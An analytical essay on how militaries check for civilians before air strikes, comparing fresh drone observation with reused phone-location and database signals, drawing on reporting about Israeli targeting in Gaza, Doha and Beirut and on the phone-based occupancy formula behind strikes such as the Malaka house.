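# Checking that no civilians are at a target: fresh observation of the site versus the signals that chose it

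## What a check before a strike has to establish

Before an air strike, military staff have to judge whether civilians are at the target, often hours or days before the bomb falls. Someone may check again after a commander has approved the target and before the aircraft releases its weapon. For this second check, staff can either take a fresh look at the site, usually through a drone's camera, or go back to the upstream signal, meaning the information used to select the target, such as a phone's location or a database entry.

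Suppose a tracking system picks up the phone of a man on a target list at a house at 8 p.m. An officer marks the house, and an aircraft is due to bomb it at 3 a.m. An Israeli intelligence source described a strike in Gaza with the same timing to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. In that case, the man and his family had moved to another house by 3 a.m., and two other families with children were in the targeted building.

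After seven hours, an officer has to check whether the man is still there, who else is there, and whether the building is still what the target file describes. A target file is the stored record of what a site or person is, where it is and why the military may attack it. The question about the building hardly arises for an ordinary family home, but it matters most for a former barracks that now houses a clinic.

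The answers go out of date at different speeds. A man can leave a house in a minute, and a household can double in an evening if relatives arrive to shelter, but a building usually changes its use over months or years. A photograph from last week may therefore be good enough to show whether the building is a clinic, but it can't show who is inside tonight. One answer also doesn't establish another, so an officer who confirms that the man is at home still has to find out whether he is alone.

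### From nomination to release

Militaries differ in their procedures and keep much of the detail secret, but published accounts describe roughly the same order. First, software or an analyst nominates a target. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army used a program of that name to mark suspected militants, and other programs to track them and detect when they entered their families' homes. Officers then confirm, with varying care, that the system has identified the person correctly. Kingsley (2024) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, that Israeli officers who had confirmed a target began planning the attack by gauging the risk to civilians. Staff also choose a weapon, and whoever has the authority approves the strike after concluding that the target's military value justifies the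 expected civilian harm.

There is then a wait before the strike, because the aircraft may be elsewhere or other targets may be ahead in the queue. Kingsley attributes the gaps of several hours in Gaza to the number of attacks. The re-check belongs in this interval. It could overturn the approval, but it is easy to leave out because the strike can go ahead without it. After the strike, some militaries assess whom they hit, and this is the only stage at which anyone can learn whether the earlier estimates were accurate.

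*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive piece by Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional strike through a similar sequence. A SIM card enters an area under watch around a disused community centre. Software matches the card to a name in the telephone company's records, and a scoring system rates the man seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, enough to class him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone, so someone does look at the site before the strike. By then, however, the analyst has already formed an expectation of what is there from a name, a score and a machine-translated text message.

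### What a phone's location establishes

A phone that is switched on stays in radio contact with nearby cell towers. Whoever runs or taps the network can note which towers receive its signal and estimate its position from where their coverage overlaps. The estimate covers an area very roughly a few hundred metres across in a dense city and several kilometres across in open country. Kingsley reported that in Gaza, a phone that seemed to be in one neighbourhood might really be in the next. Human Rights Watch adds that power cuts and damage to the telephone network make such estimates less accurate.

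In satellite positioning, the handset calculates its own position from the timing signals of several satellites, usually to within about five metres under open sky. It is less accurate indoors and between tall buildings, where the signals are weak or bounce off walls first. The phone sends nothing back to the satellites, so an outsider has to get the position from the handset, either by breaking into it or through an app that passes the data on, sometimes to companies that sell it. The buyers don't need to control any telephone network. Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, described reports to military officials that attackers had used commercially available location data against US forces in war zones.

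Hacking a target's phone reveals more than any other phone method. Three Israeli officers told Kingsley that officers sometimes did this, and in some cases could then pinpoint the target's position and read his recent step count, the direction he faced and the number of storeys he had gone up. (Many phones contain a compass, motion sensors and an air-pressure sensor, which would account for these details.) They could also listen to conversations near the phone. Hacking is therefore the only phone method that gives direct evidence of who else is in the room, though it detects only people who are talking and close enough to hear. It also takes time and resources, and officers pursuing low-ranking militants early in the war often had neither, so they relied on cell towers instead.

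Human Rights Watch concludes that neither phone tower data nor satellite positioning is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. That seems right for a crowded street, where an error of five metres can place the phone in the neighbours' home, and for a block of flats, where a map position doesn't show which floor the phone is on. It seems too strong for a phone in a farmyard, where the same error still leaves only one possible house.

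Even an exact phone location shows only where the handset is. To conclude that the suspect is there too, an officer has to assume that the number on file is still his, that he has not lent or sold the phone, and that he has it with him now. Human Rights Watch notes that people in war zones often change numbers and devices in an emergency, and six officers told Kingsley that the Israeli databases of suspects' phone numbers and home addresses sometimes held outdated entries. The system can therefore locate a phone correctly while someone else is holding it, and the location data would not reveal the error.

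A target's phone also gives almost no information about the rest of the household unless someone listens through it. Israeli officers sometimes tried to find out who else was in a building by tracing the phones of other people known to have lived there before the war, which could take more than an hour per building. This can find neighbours who stayed, but it misses toddlers, who have no phones, and families who arrived recently and were never on the list.

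### What images show, and what roofs and darkness hide

A drone can show people whom nobody knew to look for, which no phone record can do. Human Rights Watch noted after an earlier conflict in Gaza that Israeli drones can stay over an area for many hours and often combine radar, optical cameras, infrared cameras and lasers. In daylight and clear air, their video shows people walking, children in a yard, and cars coming and going. If a crew watches long enough, it can build up a pattern of life, a picture of who uses the site and when.

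The limits of aerial observation are easy to forget with a sharp picture on the screen. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), a study of how militaries interpret aerial images, starts with the most basic limit, which is that a camera records only a certain area for a certain time. Many strikes hit buildings or take place at night, and both conditions make people much harder to detect. The house at 3 a.m. combines these two conditions, which are among the worst. In the dark, crews often rely on infrared, which registers warmth. It clearly shows a person crossing a yard but not one asleep under a concrete roof, because the sensor picks up the temperature of the roof. Infrared also doesn't show colour, so a red cross painted on a clinic may disappear, and drone video often comes without sound. Cloud, smoke and dust can block an optical camera's view and degrade an infrared image.

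An analyst can learn a lot from satellite images about what a building is, but very little about who is in it. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers roughly 30 centimetres of ground, so walls, gates, vehicles and a painted playground are easy to make out, while a person seen from above fills only a pixel or two. Each image also records a single instant, and the next may be hours or days away. Cloud hides the ground from optical satellites. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness and can pick out structures and vehicles, but they cannot show the people inside a house.

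Someone has to interpret all of these images, and that person usually knows why the site is on the list. Krebs describes how confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, can skew the interpretation of drone video. In the Airwars story, software classifies four people loading trucks as men of military age, based on their size and gait. The analyst, who has already seen the suspicious text message, concludes that the crates are probably connected with recent attacks. Video can also draw attention away from other evidence. Krebs cites an experiment by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods in which people managed a simulated emergency using a live aerial feed alongside written and spoken reports. Nearly all of them missed important changes that were in the reports but not in the video. Krebs considers drone pictures essential but complains that viewers seldom know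 where the blind spots are.

### Fresh or old, independent or reused

People tend to confuse two properties of a check. The first is whether its information dates from just before the strike or from earlier. The second is whether its source is independent of the source used to choose the target, meaning that their errors have different causes. A check that only consults the original source again is not independent. At the house with the phone, shortly before 3 a.m., a check could use new or earlier information, from either an independent source or the original one.

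| Check | Fresh? | Independent of the phone? | What it can correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A drone crew watches the house | Yes | Yes | A belief that the house is empty, if anyone comes into view |
| An officer takes a new reading of the same phone | Yes | No | The man's position, if he took the phone with him |
| An analyst opens a satellite image from last month | No | Yes | A mistake about what the building is |
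| An officer rereads the 8 p.m. location in the target file | No | No | A copying error, at most |

A new phone reading is the easiest evidence to overrate because it is recent. It is useful, since a phone that has moved across town is a good reason to call off the strike. But if the number belongs to the wrong man, repeated readings will keep locating the wrong man. The officer also learns nothing from them about the other people in the house. A month-old image does show the house, so the officer can mistake it for a check of who is there now, but the families sheltering there tonight may have arrived yesterday.

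Whether a check is independent depends on how the target was chosen, not on the type of sensor. If an analyst picked out the building from a satellite image, taking it for a weapons store, a second analyst who studies the same image is reusing the source. Phone data showing forty handsets inside every night would be the independent check. Even a check that uses a separate sensor can lose its independence when people interpret what the sensor shows. A drone's camera shares no errors with a phone network, but a crew that has been told in its briefing that a militant is in the house may see a militant in whoever steps outside.

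### Why absence is harder to confirm than presence

Seeing a child in the yard establishes that a civilian is there. Seeing an empty yard establishes much less, because the house could be full of people who are asleep. How far an empty picture should reassure a commander depends on the detection probability, the chance that a look at the site reveals a person who is there. That chance is high over an open road at noon, so seeing nobody is good evidence that nobody is there, but it is close to zero over a concrete house at 3 a.m., where seeing nobody is little reason to think the house is empty.

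Phones have the same weakness. A ringing phone shows only that there is a phone in the house, and one that doesn't ring may mean that the building is empty, the battery is flat or the cell tower is down. Human Rights Watch warns that militaries using tower data to locate civilians could wrongly conclude that an area has few or none, and attack it on that basis. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, but do not specify how much checking they must do before taking a lack of phone signals to mean that no civilians are present.

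Watching a house for longer helps only to the extent that the people inside come out. Families sheltering from bombardment have good reason to stay indoors, so several hours of video may add little to the first ten minutes. A crew can better judge whether the house is empty if it began watching before dusk, knew roughly how many people were inside, and counted them as they left. Without a starting count, a crew watching at 3 a.m. can report only that nobody has come into view.

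## Gaza, 2023–24: strikes on homes where a phone had been located

Two news investigations, based largely on interviews with anonymous Israeli officers, describe how the army went from identifying a name in a database to bombing a family's house. Abraham, reporting for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with the targeting software during the war. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Neither investigation follows a single strike through every stage, but the accounts are consistent enough to show the usual process for targeting a low-ranking suspect in the autumn of 2023.

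In earlier wars the army bombed private homes only to kill senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the target's rank, find his address and contact details, and confirm in real time that he was at home. That was feasible for a few dozen people. Hours after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters too, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The number of potential targets rose into the tens of thousands.

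### From a name to an address

Officers told +972 Magazine that the process began with Lavender, a program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. Its developers had trained it on data about known members to find other people with similar characteristics. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found it had been right about Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of cases. From then on, officers could act on a name without examining the intelligence behind it.

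A sample like that shows how often the program was right on average, but not whether it was right about any particular man. The people it marked wrongly included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant or used a phone that one had once owned. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. If the sample's error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 did not belong to an armed wing. The number could be higher. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the army lowered the score required for a strike on days when it ran short of targets.

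Officers also needed a phone and an address. Israeli databases listed both for suspected militants. In one common method that Kingsley describes, software compared the phone's current location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system flagged the phone and recorded its calls for Arabic-speaking soldiers to hear, though some units used automatic translation. A match is reasonable evidence that the phone hasn't passed to a stranger who lives elsewhere, since it would then probably be at another address at night. But the locations would also match if the man had left his phone at home with his wife or son.

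Ordinary families under bombardment have reason to change phones and addresses. Changes of phone make such records unreliable, and both kinds of change could also count against a person. According to +972 Magazine, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, wrote in a 2021 book about automated targeting that frequent changes of phone or address could raise a person's score.

### A man's voice, then an alert

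Before approving a strike on a junior suspect, an officer checked that the target was a man by listening to the voice on the phone. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice suggested that the program had made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and thought he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The check could add slightly more than that, because it could catch a phone that a man had given to his wife. It couldn't catch a phone he had given to his son or brother, or a civilian man whom Lavender had scored wrongly. B. said that most of the program's mistakes came from phones that other men were using.

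Some units treated a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his own role in Hamas's armed wing. That is good evidence even if the score was wrong or the number out of date, because it comes from the person now using the phone. Three officers told Kingsley that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough.

The army then had to find the man, and officers considered his home the easiest place to do so. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's house. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The sources did not explain how the programs located people, but B. described bombs hitting the home of whoever now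 had the phone, which suggests that the programs tracked the handset.

An alert therefore confirmed, at best, that the phone had returned to the house. Nobody had confirmed who was carrying it or counted the people inside. The alert did suggest that civilians were there, since a man who comes home in the evening usually comes home to his family. Another officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten other people, most likely women and children. Officers expected civilians in the homes, and the approval rules allowed for their presence.

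One source said officers could risk up to 15 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, and another said 20. Officers usually estimated the number with a formula based on the building's pre-war residents and phone use in the surrounding area. The limit determined how much a second look could have changed. Under a limit of 20, an officer who had estimated six civilians and then found five more could still go ahead. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because officers couldn't bomb a house with the whole family at home. Commanders then raised it again.

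Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save more expensive ones. It therefore chose buildings of a few storeys, which a bomb would bring down on everyone inside. This made knowing who else was in the building much more important than knowing which room the suspect was in.

### Seven hours

B. recalled that the air force came at 5 a.m. and bombed all the houses officers had marked, and some of those markings were many hours old. The intelligence source who described the 3 a.m. strike based on information from 8 p.m. did not say whether the two families in the house had arrived in the meantime or been there all along. A new phone reading at 2:45 a.m. would probably have saved them even if no one knew they were there, provided the target had taken his phone when he moved.

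Three sources told +972 Magazine that they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the target was out, and one said this had happened to him many times. One officer said that they sometimes checked the location again and sometimes settled for knowing that the target had been in the house within the last few hours. He might since have gone to sleep somewhere else, such as underground.

A more thorough check can become outdated just as quickly. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad. Seven hours before the strike, intelligence officers had checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women. Two people familiar with the attack told Kingsley that the money changer had already left.

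Confirming a target's position, even at the moment of the strike, does not protect the relatives who are with him. On the evening of 10 October 2023, Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, was visiting his siblings' home when a fighter jet bombed it, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. Checking his phone's location again could only have supported the decision to strike, because he was there. When the air force targeted his own home in 2014, it telephoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone got out. A warning makes it less important to know exactly who is inside, because the residents can leave, but it also lets the target leave, as al-Najjar did in 2014.

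Officers had little chance to learn from such cases. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to bereaved relatives' phone calls after a strike to find out whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time, and often knew only that the building had blown up. The 90 percent figure came from checking names, so it doesn't measure how often the right man was at home when the bomb fell.

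### What careful listening could find

The most careful officers also used phones to check for the rest of the household. A hacked phone's microphone can pick up a family that a concrete roof hides from a drone, at least while they are awake and talking. An officer who knows the target's voice can also tell whether the target is carrying the phone. Hacking can therefore correct a mistake that a new location reading would repeat, even though both checks depend on the same phone.

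Officers sometimes traced the phones of a building's other pre-war residents, and a mistake about the target's number did not affect those traces. If four of those phones are located at the building after midnight, an officer has good reason to think that some of the neighbours are asleep inside, probably with their children. The method is much safer for raising an estimate of how many civilians are inside than for lowering it.

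Officers often skipped these checks for lack of time, but the army could probably have staffed much of the work by reassigning some of the hundreds of intelligence officers who were searching for new targets. By Kingsley's count, Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, or about 600 a day. If each had hit a separate home, which overstates the number of homes, and officers had spent an hour tracing phones for each one, the checks would have taken 600 hours a day, or about 75 people on eight-hour shifts. The tracing could take longer than an hour, and someone would have had to repeat it shortly before the strike.

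B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. One intelligence source defended the shortcuts to +972 Magazine, saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and that the army had to live with the risk of killing civilians or attacking by mistake. But another officer, C., said nobody cared if an attack fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. If so, the army lost very little by cancelling a doubtful strike, which weakens the source's defence.

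The hour needed for tracing also does not explain why the air force bombed houses that the target had left. A new location reading takes far less work than tracing, and a program that could detect a man's arrival could presumably detect his departure, unless he had switched off his phone or left it behind. None of the officers explained why a departure did not cancel the strike.

### The military's reply

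The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called some of the claims "baseless in fact". It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition, and that staff must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike individually. It also rejected claims of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The military separately told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

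Both accounts could be accurate, because the military was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they and their colleagues did. The required examination also concerns whether a person is a lawful target. Nothing in the statement requires anyone to locate him again, or to look at the house, just before the bomb falls. The military did say that it reviews targets before strikes, but it was explaining how it chooses munitions to suit a building and its surroundings. An army could therefore follow every directive in the statement and still bomb the house at 3 a.m. on information from 8 p.m.

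Both investigations found long gaps between the last check and the strike, and that some officers accepted a Lavender listing as sufficient. These findings deserve more confidence than the figure of 20 seconds, which comes mainly from B. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims without access to the systems. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

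Accounts of how long the practice lasted are hard to reconcile. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two. But the army approved the general use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war, and another source said that the tracking programs took some weeks to include everyone Lavender had marked. Kingsley reports that the rules tightened in stages from November 2023, and that by late January officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in nearly all strikes on low-ranking militants.

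### What drone crews describe

Two serving Israeli drone pilots describe a very different check in NBC News' *Israel's secret air war in Gaza and the West Bank*, from November 2023. They said that they assess possible civilian deaths in real time and plan beforehand what to do if children enter the area. The military also showed the broadcaster five videos of crews deciding whether to strike. In one, a pilot sees children beside a building and then loses sight of them. The crew rightly assumes that they are still nearby and does not strike.

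An Israeli drone officer, Captain D., told Newsweek that anyone on the communications line can abort a strike even after it has been approved, and that this is not uncommon. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, cites a 2022 analysis by the Israeli researcher Liran Antebi, who found that drones had already allowed crews to cancel strikes in real time during the 2021 campaign in Gaza. The network also asks how drones could have killed so many journalists when crews had such tools.

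There is little reason to doubt that crews called off strikes, but the videos don't show how often. The military selected the videos, and the people in them are outdoors, where a camera can see them. An official also declined to say whether drones or jets carried out most of the military's strikes. Internal military assessments that Kingsley obtained are better evidence about the wider campaign. Throughout November and December 2023, air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, with little or no effect for at least several weeks. The analysts would have had no reason to keep asking if crews had already been watching most houses before a strike.

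### Doha, Gaza and Beirut, 2025–26

Later strikes have raised the same questions about phones and timing. On 9 September 2025, Israel attacked Hamas leaders meeting in Doha, Qatar, to discuss an American proposal for an agreement. The leaders survived, and Hamas named one of them its overall leader the following July (al-Mughrabi, 2026, *Who is Hamas' new leader Khalil Al-Hayya?*). Accounts of how they survived differ. Kleiman, in *Did Hamas leaders escape Israeli strike by leaving their phones behind?*, relayed Arab media reports that the men had misled Israeli tracking by leaving their phones on the table when they went to another room to pray. He also noted a report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat that they had been in a separate residence all along.

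Accounts published a year later suggest that the leaders were in the separate building. Rozen (2026), in the Hebrew article *A year later*, summarises Turkish reports of an internal Hamas inquiry. They say that the leaders had exchanged their personal phones for secure ones, and that al-Hayya's son insisted on moving the leaders to another building. Their discussion began at 2:12 p.m. and the first missiles hit at 3:46 p.m., killing the son. Gulf Times' *Alaraby airs special investigative report 9/9... Israel's Failed Attempt* (2026) summarises a television investigation that also placed the delegation in a nearby building, but dated the change of meeting place to several days before the attack.

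These later accounts are not two independent confirmations, because one relies on Hamas's own inquiry and the other partly on the head of security for its delegation. They are still more plausible than the story about the table. The Turkish reports put the number of missiles at twelve, and moving to the next room would have given little protection against that many. The phones may still have misled Israel if someone kept the leaders' personal handsets in the building it hit, but none of these reports establishes where the handsets were.

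Accounts of a strike in Gaza in early October 2026 conflict in a similar way. Halabi (2026), in *Israeli strike targeted Hamas leader dubbed 'Sinwar's successor,' but he survived*, cites a senior official who said that Ali al-Amoudi, a Hamas leader, was in the apartment and survived with moderate injuries, which would mean that Israel had located him correctly. Hamas sources in The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS CHIEF ESCAPES* (2026) said that he had left about three hours earlier, after a warning, which would mean that Israel's information was out of date.

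In Beirut, the results varied widely within a single campaign. New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* examines attacks from March and April 2026. On 23 March, a missile killed Muhammad Ali Kourani, whom Israel identified as an operative of Iran's Quds Force, in one room of an apartment in the Mar Takla area, about an hour after he arrived. His wife and children survived in other rooms. Wes Bryant, a former chief of civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, thought Israel had probably combined phone location with human sources and might have known which room Kourani was in. If so, Israel had information from an independent source that was far fresher than the seven-hour-old checks in Gaza. Bryant still attributed the family's survival to "pure luck".

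On 5 April, two small bombs went through the roof of a residential building in Ain Saadeh, east of Beirut. They killed Pierre and Flavia Moawad and their neighbour Roula Mattar, who had come upstairs for coffee. The intended target reportedly survived. Local media suggested that someone linked to Hezbollah had rented the apartment above the Moawads, but the Lebanese army found no evidence of new tenants. New Lines could not establish whether Israel had misidentified the target, been wrong about when he was there, hit the wrong floor, or attacked despite its doubts. A drone overhead would have helped little with most of these questions, because it can't show which floor a visitor has gone to.

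At about 1:28 a.m. on 18 March, munitions hit the eighth and ninth floors of a building in the Zuqaq al-Blat district and killed Jad Kobeissi, a 15-year-old asleep on the seventh. Bryant suggested that Israel might have known only which floor or section its target was in. Seven hours later, in the same district, a missile killed Mohammad Sherri, a director at a Hezbollah-affiliated television station, and his wife in their bedroom. Israel had evidently found the right apartment that time, but the law presumes that journalists are civilians, and checking a man's location cannot show whether he is a lawful target.

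Bryant judged that planners had anticipated and accepted most of the civilian harm he had seen in Israel's campaign. Outsiders cannot compare that judgement with the military's forecasts for these buildings, because Israel has never publicly explained how it estimates the civilian harm a strike will cause.

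## Gaza, 2023–24: estimating who was inside from neighbourhood phone use

Israel has not published its method, but 17 soldiers and officials described to Kingsley the model that intelligence officers in Gaza routinely used when they lacked better information about a building. The model produced an occupancy estimate, the number of people thought to be inside, without requiring anyone to observe the building or trace its residents.

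### The formula

The army's map divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. Staff estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that cell towers received. They then compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to infer what share of the residents were still there. To get from the sector to one building, officers typically assumed that the people who lived in it had fled at the same rate as their neighbours. Written out, the calculation is:

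> share remaining = phone use in the sector now ÷ phone use there before the war
>
> estimated people inside = the building's pre-war residents × share remaining

+972 Magazine's sources described much the same calculation, and said the pre-war number came from the building's size and its list of residents. In their example, half a neighbourhood has left, so the software counts a house that usually has ten residents as holding five. The phone counts might be 2,000 before the war and 1,000 now. A house of seven would be counted as holding 3.5 people, and the sources recalled that the software produced fractions. A fraction is reasonable as an average over many houses, but it suggests that the figure describes a typical house in the sector rather than the one the air force is about to bomb.

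A soldier described a cruder version to The Washington Post. His unit had orders to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided by the number thought to live there. If a building's occupancy came out at 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and the analysts could pass the building to a commander to decide whether to bomb it. The threshold is odd because it doesn't limit how many people might die. At 25 percent occupancy, an eight-person house has two people inside and a 200-person tower block has 50.

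Two other people told the newspaper that the army also ran image recognition on drone footage to help count the people in an area. Kingsley's sources said the estimates relied mainly on phone use. Both accounts could be right, since units worked differently, but counting the people visible across a district doesn't show how many are inside one house.

In previous wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house and entered the number in the target file. The formula replaced that work. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said that in the first week officers didn't really count the people in each house because they couldn't tell who was at home, so for some strikes there may have been no count for the formula to replace.

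### When a missing phone is not a missing person

The formula counts a phone that drops off the network as a person who has left. But Gaza had been without mains electricity since 11 October 2023, according to *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2023), a bulletin from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. Damage and fuel shortages also repeatedly brought down the telephone network.

Suppose 60 percent of a sector's residents have stayed, but half of their phones have flat batteries. The army detects only 30 percent of the pre-war phones, so it estimates that a ten-person house holds three people, when the neighbourhood average would put six there. More data doesn't correct this error, because flat batteries and dead towers both lower the estimate, and they do so in every sector without power.

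The soldier who spoke to The Washington Post also objected that the calculation ignored children, who have no phones. This matters less in the version Kingsley describes, because children are missing from both the pre-war and current phone counts. They drop out of the ratio, provided that families with children left at the same rate as everyone else. It matters much more if analysts divide phones by people. Human Rights Watch cites 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before the war, for a population of about 2.3 million, or roughly 0.45 per person. Without a correction, a district that nobody had left would show 45 percent occupancy, and the light would turn green while 55 percent of a district's residents were still there. The soldier's objection suggests that his unit made no correction.

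Location errors are a smaller problem for a sector than for a single house, because some phones wrongly placed inside the sector will offset others wrongly placed outside it. But when a crowded sector borders an empty one, more phones are wrongly placed outside the crowded sector than inside it. The crowded sector then looks emptier than it is, and a mistake there would kill the most people. Losing a tower makes this worse, because nearby phones either disappear from the data or connect to a more distant tower.

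### The exposed data and the old census

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be the Israeli army's operational data in the source code of its public evacuation website. The military had apparently posted it by mistake. For each of 620 blocks, the data listed population figures, civilian movements, the Israeli military presence, a running total of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. Researchers mapped the military presence and found that it matched the state of the invasion in mid-November 2023.

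Human Rights Watch said in *Gaza* (2024), the press release that accompanied the findings, that the data appeared to relate both to monitoring the evacuation and to projecting civilian harm from attacks. The organisation could not definitively confirm the data's source or how the military used it, and the military did not answer its letter of 13 May. Still, the number of blocks and the kind of information match what officers described to journalists closely enough that coincidence seems unlikely.

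The population figures were consistent with a census about ten years old. The effect depends on where the old numbers enter the calculation. If a district's population grows by 2.5 percent a year, it is about 28 percent larger after ten years, so a house listed with ten residents would on average have nearly 13, and the formula would start too low. But if analysts also divide the number of people detected in a district by its old population, they overestimate the share remaining, which roughly cancels the first error. An old census is therefore probably less dangerous than phones going undetected because their batteries are dead. It also can't be the main reason for the worst errors, because no plausible birth rate would increase a household from 16 people to 52.

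### Families who sheltered together

Three officers told Kingsley that the model ignored that people gather in large groups during wartime. This is the model's most serious fault, because it would remain even if every phone worked and the army knew exactly where each one was.

In a hypothetical sector of 100 houses with ten residents each, 80 percent of the people leave, and the 200 who stay move into the ten strongest houses, 20 to a house. The army correctly measures the share remaining as 20 percent, so the formula gives two people for every house. This adds up to the right total for the sector, but the estimate is slightly too high for each of the 90 empty houses and ten times too low for each of the ten where people are sheltering.

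Officers also applied an average that included empty houses to houses they had reason to think were occupied. When the army bombed a home because a tracking program such as "Where's Daddy?" had placed a suspect there, it already had some evidence that the household had not left, because families mostly flee or stay together. If half the neighbourhood has gone and the father of a family of ten is at home, all ten are most likely there, but the formula still gives a total of five.

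One of +972 Magazine's sources called the model "not connected to reality", because the people in a home during the war had no connection to those listed as living there before the war. He recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. In earlier operations the army had watched homes to check whether the estimates were right, but it had stopped doing this to save time.

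The model could detect crowding across a whole district, but it was bound to miss a crowded house in a district that had emptied. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes the control room in Beersheba, in southern Israel, where officers followed the population on a colour-coded map. Green zones had lost up to 75 percent of their residents, and blue zones, all in the south, held up to three times their normal population. In a blue zone, the formula could estimate 30 people where ten had lived before the war.

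### The Malaka house, 16 November 2023

Before the war, sixteen members of the extended Malaka family lived in a three-storey house in the Zeitoun neighbourhood, on the edge of Gaza City. Two surviving brothers, Hazem and Nidal Malaka, told Kingsley that dozens of relatives moved in after the war began, and that 52 people were on the bottom two floors when the strike hit. The oldest was Jamal, the 64-year-old head of the family, and the youngest was his two-year-old granddaughter, Sham. The brothers drew a family tree naming everyone and supplied photographs of many of them.

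By their count, at least 42 people died and ten survived. Hazem lost his pregnant wife, his son and his daughter. He said most of the dead were missing from official records because their bodies lay under the rubble and never reached a hospital. Al Arabiya's *Gaza authorities* (2023) reported on 19 November that the health ministry had released the names of 41 members of the family killed in a strike on their home in Zeitoun. The two totals are close, but relatives were probably the source of both.

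The military told Kingsley that it had been trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. It did not give its estimate of how many civilians were in the house, and outsiders don't know what share of residents it thought remained in the sector. Kingsley describes the neighbourhood as largely depopulated by then and concludes that the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians.

| Share of the sector's residents still there | Estimate for a house with 16 pre-war residents |
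| --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 1.6 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 67 percent | 10.7 |
| 100 percent | 16 |
| 325 percent | 52 |

At 25 percent, an illustrative figure for a largely empty area, the formula gives four people, a thirteenth of the number in the house. The 67 percent comes from a much higher estimate for the north as a whole. *807 thousand Palestinians still reside in Gaza and North Gaza Governorates* (2023), by the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, put the population of the two northern governorates at 807,000 on the evening of 11 November. The original population was 1.2 million, according to *PCBS* (2023), a report from the Palestinian news agency WAFA. *Palestinian Authority*, a report from the German news agency dpa, noted that this estimate also relied partly on telephone company data and that nobody could verify it independently. The dispute over how many people had stayed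 in the north hardly matters for this house, because the formula would have missed 36 of the 52 even if no one had left Zeitoun. It would have given the right number only if the sector had held more than three times its normal population.

The estimate also affected who had to approve a strike. At the start of the war, mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. An estimate of four was under that limit, while a correct count of 52 would have exceeded it.

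### Looking for phones during an outage

Tracing the phones of the pre-war residents might not have corrected the estimate. Kingsley reports that phone reception failed across Gaza several hours before the strike on the Malaka house. BBC's *Gaza faces communications blackout due to lack of fuel* (2023) quotes the telephone companies as saying they had run out of energy to run their networks. An officer who tried to trace the residents during the outage might have found no phones at the house and concluded that it was empty.

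That mistake was avoidable, because phones had gone silent across the whole territory at once and the phone companies had announced the reason. Silence from one house therefore didn't show whether anyone was inside. The latest usable readings were from before the outage and would have been hours old. Even a perfect trace of all 16 pre-war residents would have missed the relatives who had moved in, since the army's records presumably listed those relatives at their old addresses.

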